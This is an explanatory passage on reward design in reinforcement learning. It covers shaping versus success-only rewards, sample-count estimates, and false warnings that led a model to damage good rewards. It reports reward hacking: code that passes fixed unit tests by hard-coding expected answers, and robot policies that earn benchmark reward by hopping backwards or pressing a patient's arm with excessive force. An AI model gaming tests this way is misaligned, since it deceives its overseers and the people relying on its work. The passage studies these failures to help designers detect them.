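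The warnings could also do harm. In a small test with three runs per task, removing the flooding warning raised success in the corridor task from 71% to 100%, probably because false alarms had led the model to change good rewards. The running robots had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. The model then removed useful parts of the reward. Replacing the warning rule stopped these false alarms but didn't reliably improve the robots' performance. One of them, a hopping robot, reached a return of 882 with longer training on the original reward, compared with 525 when the reward was repaired.

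Repairing the reward also did not help with the hardest grid worlds. Every method stayed below 1% on the blocked-door task and on a task with six rooms, so reward design may not be the main obstacle there.

### Using only the task reward

Rewarding only success prevents several of these faults, because the agent gets no reward for looping, stopping near the goal, or deadlocking. The expected return is also easy to interpret, since it equals the probability of success when the reward for success is 1 and there is no discounting. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training without shaping gave the highest success rates on the lava and four-room tasks, although its lead over the human-written reward on the lava task was tiny.

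Without shaping, an agent may need many samples to find its first successes. On the key-and-door task, agents without shaping succeeded only 4.7% of the time after 4,500 episodes, while those with a human-written shaping reward reached 100% within 3,000. A designer can estimate the number of samples needed beforehand by running an untrained agent. If it never succeeds in 10,000 episodes, its chance of success per episode is probably below 3 in 10,000, and it will need help such as shaping, a curriculum or demonstrations. If it succeeds once in 174 attempts, as a random player does on the worked Sokoban level, the task reward alone may well be enough.

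Language models are often rewarded only for success. Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its unit tests. Such rewards are more practical for a language model than for a maze agent that moves at random, because earlier training has usually taught the model enough to get some answers right.

Even without a shaping reward, a program has to measure success, and an agent can satisfy the measurement without doing what the designer wants. Code can pass a fixed set of unit tests by returning the expected answers for those inputs. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolved circuit that was supposed to produce its own oscillating signal but picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead.

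*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives examples from simulated robots. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much as the trained policies. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

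Watching successful episodes can reveal the backward hopping, but it is a poor way to detect excessive force. The raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved helping a patient. A designer who relies on a success signal therefore needs to record other things that matter, such as contact force, even if the reward doesn't include them.
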